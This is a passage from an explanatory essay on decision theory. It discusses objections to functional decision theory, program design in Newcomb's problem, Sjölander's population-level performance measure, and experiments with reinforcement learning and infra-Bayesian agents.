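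A defender can reply that the agent only needs to know whether a prediction would have changed along with her decision, whatever notation the predictor uses. This reply works for a predictor who simulates her in detail, but it is much less clear that it works for one who only reasons somewhat as she does. Levinstein and Soares accept that they lack a theory of similarity between algorithms. The same uncertainty affects Neal's statistical predictor. FDT agrees with CDT if the people the predictor sampled took one box or two because of their upbringing, but perhaps not if they reached their choices by reasoning like the chooser's.

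*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) tries to get similar results without counterpossibles. Its agents are uncertain about their own policy and about other agents, and they treat their own behaviour as linked to that of agents that work alike. Conditioning on an act therefore changes what an agent expects similar agents to do. This approach uses only ordinary probabilities, but it is a form of EDT. An agent that conditions on its act after reading the termite letter would presumably still pay.

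### Refusing to pay a dollar

MacAskill notes that FDT has attracted far more interest in the online rationalist community than among academic decision theorists. Many of the academics' objections concern cases where FDT requires people to knowingly accept a loss. Schwarz describes a man with a secret that would ruin him if it came out. A blackmailer will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. She is extremely good at predicting who will pay, though not infallible, and the man is certain he will never be in such a situation again. According to FDT, he should refuse, because people who refuse rarely get blackmailed. Schwarz replies that the man *is* being blackmailed, and that avoiding blackmail is not among his options.

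MacAskill's example has higher stakes. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left one contains a bomb, and the right one is empty but costs $100. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion cases put the bomb there on the prediction that the agent would take the right box. According to FDT, the agent should take the left box, even though this will kill her.

The defence is that a policy should be judged by its results across all the cases it covers. Someone disposed to take the left box saves $100 every time except once in a trillion trillion, which is a good bargain unless her life is worth more than 10²⁶ dollars to her. That is a good reason to want the disposition beforehand, but it does not show that she should act on it after seeing the bomb, when she knows that hers is the exceptional case. Schwarz concedes that neither side can prove its verdict from premises the other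 accepts.

Yudkowsky and Soares put more weight on how well their agents do overall. Schwarz answers that this depends on which cases one compares. Among people who have already received the blackmailer's demand, those who pay $1 do far better than those who refuse. Followers of FDT do better only if one also counts the demands they never receive, and even then they could do worse if someone set out to punish anyone who follows FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares consider such problems unfair because they reward or punish people for how they reach a decision, whereas Newcomb's predictor responds only to which boxes she expects people to take.

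Schwarz therefore offers a case without a hostile predictor. A man is deciding whether to have children. Having them would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than never have been born, and he believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. FDT advises him to have children, because under the opposite policy his father would probably not have had him. The advice still looks perverse, because he already exists, whatever he decides.

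Schwarz thinks one can get most of the benefits by changing what agents want. If each of two identical prisoners cares about the other's sentence as much as her own, CDT tells both to stay silent. A proud man who would rather be ruined than submit will refuse to pay a blackmailer, who then has no reason to approach him. These agents still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz believes such situations practically never arise.

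### Choosing a program

Someone who builds an agent can rank policies without supposing anything impossible. Bounded optimality already ranks programs by their expected results. Suppose the predictor reads the program before filling the boxes and predicts correctly with probability 0.99. A program that takes one box earns $990,000 on average, and a program that takes both earns $11,000. The designer could install either program, and her choice between them causes the prediction. So even a designer who follows CDT will install the one-boxing program.

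The best program agrees with FDT in the other cases too, provided that the predictors can read it.

| Case | EDT | CDT | Best program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | one box | both boxes | one box |
| Smoking lesion, with no craving to notice | abstain | smoke | smoke |
| Driver in the desert | keep the money | keep the money | pay |
| Counterfactual mugging | refuse | refuse | pay |
| XOR blackmail | pay | refuse | refuse |

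A critic of FDT can accept the last column as advice to designers. The dispute is about what an agent should do when she is already running and can see that following her program is about to make her worse off.

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that both sides say their theory does better without stating how they measure performance. He imagines a policymaker who could get a whole population to adopt a decision theory d, for instance through education. He measures d's performance by E(U(d)), the average utility people would then have.

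His main result concerns personal decision theory, under which each agent picks the act that would be best for her in particular. His version of CDT instead picks the act with the best average effect across the population. Suppose that 60 per cent of people would be happy only if they smoked, and the other 40 per cent only if they didn't. If everyone follows his CDT, everyone smokes and 60 per cent are happy. If everyone follows personal decision theory, all of them are. Sjölander proves that no theory scores higher than personal decision theory if two assumptions hold:

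- Agents have correct beliefs about whatever their theory tells them to maximise.
- A decision theory affects people's utility only through the acts it leads to.

The conclusion depends mostly on the first assumption. For personal decision theory, it means that every agent knows exactly what utility each act would bring her. Unsurprisingly, agents who know this and choose the best act do best, and they don't need to average over uncertain outcomes. Most causal theorists also use the agent's own credences, not population averages. Sjölander suspects that some of them already had something like his personal theory in mind.

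Newcomb's problem can violate the second assumption, because a person's decision theory may show in her body language or brain activity and so affect the prediction. His theorem then does not apply, but his measure does. Let x be the small prize and z the large one. Let Δ be how much more likely the predictor is to predict two boxes if people follow CDT instead of EDT. CDT scores higher if

Δ < x/z.

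With the usual prizes, x/z is 0.001. If following EDT rather than CDT raises the chance of a one-box prediction from 0.45 to 0.55, followers of EDT average $550,000 and followers of CDT $451,000. If the predictor uses only birthplace and height, Δ is 0 and followers of CDT average $1,000 more. This assumes that the predictor is equally likely to predict two boxes under any two theories that lead to the same choice. Every theory that always takes one box therefore gets the same score, so the measure cannot distinguish FDT from EDT in this problem.

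The formula shows what the argument about riches depends on, but it does not settle that argument. Lewis could accept every number and reply that the policymaker is choosing what to teach people, which is a different question from what someone should take once the boxes are full.

### Agents that learn

The same issue arises in reinforcement learning, where an agent comes to prefer the actions that bring more reward. The usual theory assumes that the environment responds to the agent's actions, not its policy. James Bell and colleagues showed in 2021 that when the environment does respond to the policy, agents that learn the value of each action can settle only on ratifiable policies. They therefore cannot settle on taking one box, which is not ratifiable.

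In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a small agent that evaluates policies directly. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning for agents whose hypotheses are too simple to include the true description of the world. It represents some uncertainty by a set of hypotheses without probabilities, and applies the worst-case rule to policies. When an observation rules out a possibility, the agent records what its policy would have earned there, so that its later choices stay consistent with the original plan.

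In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds $1 and the opaque box holds $10 or nothing. The agent chooses a probability p of taking one box. A predictor with accuracy α reads this policy and predicts one box with probability p(2α − 1) + (1 − α). If α is 0.9, always taking one box earns $9 on average and always taking both earns $2. Taking one box is better whenever α is above 0.55, which is also Lewis's threshold for prizes in that ratio. At each level of accuracy, the agent's policy and reward, averaged over 1,000 episodes, matched the best policy and the best possible reward.

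The test is weak. Aryal and colleagues gave the agent the prizes, the predictor's accuracy and the way the prediction depends on the policy, so it had nothing to learn and no uncertainty to which the worst-case rule could apply. Any program that compared policies with the same formula would have made the same choices, and, as Aryal and colleagues acknowledge, an agent that followed EDT would also take one box.

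They tested learning in a different setting, where no one predicts the agent's choices. The agent repeatedly chooses between two arms that give a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, without knowing which is which. In risky worlds, the better arm sometimes causes a loss of 1,000. Unlike an ordinary Bayesian agent, which must start with a probability that the world is risky, the infra-Bayesian agent assigns none. Regret is how far an agent's reward falls short of what the best policy would earn for someone who knows the true world.

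| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median total regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, starting credence 0.99 | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, starting credence 0.01 | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, starting credence 0.01 | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The Bayesian agents in the table always take the arm with the higher expected reward. A Bayesian agent with an accurate starting credence does as well as the infra-Bayesian one in dangerous worlds and has far less regret in safe ones. The worst-case rule helps when the starting credence is badly wrong and the world is dangerous.
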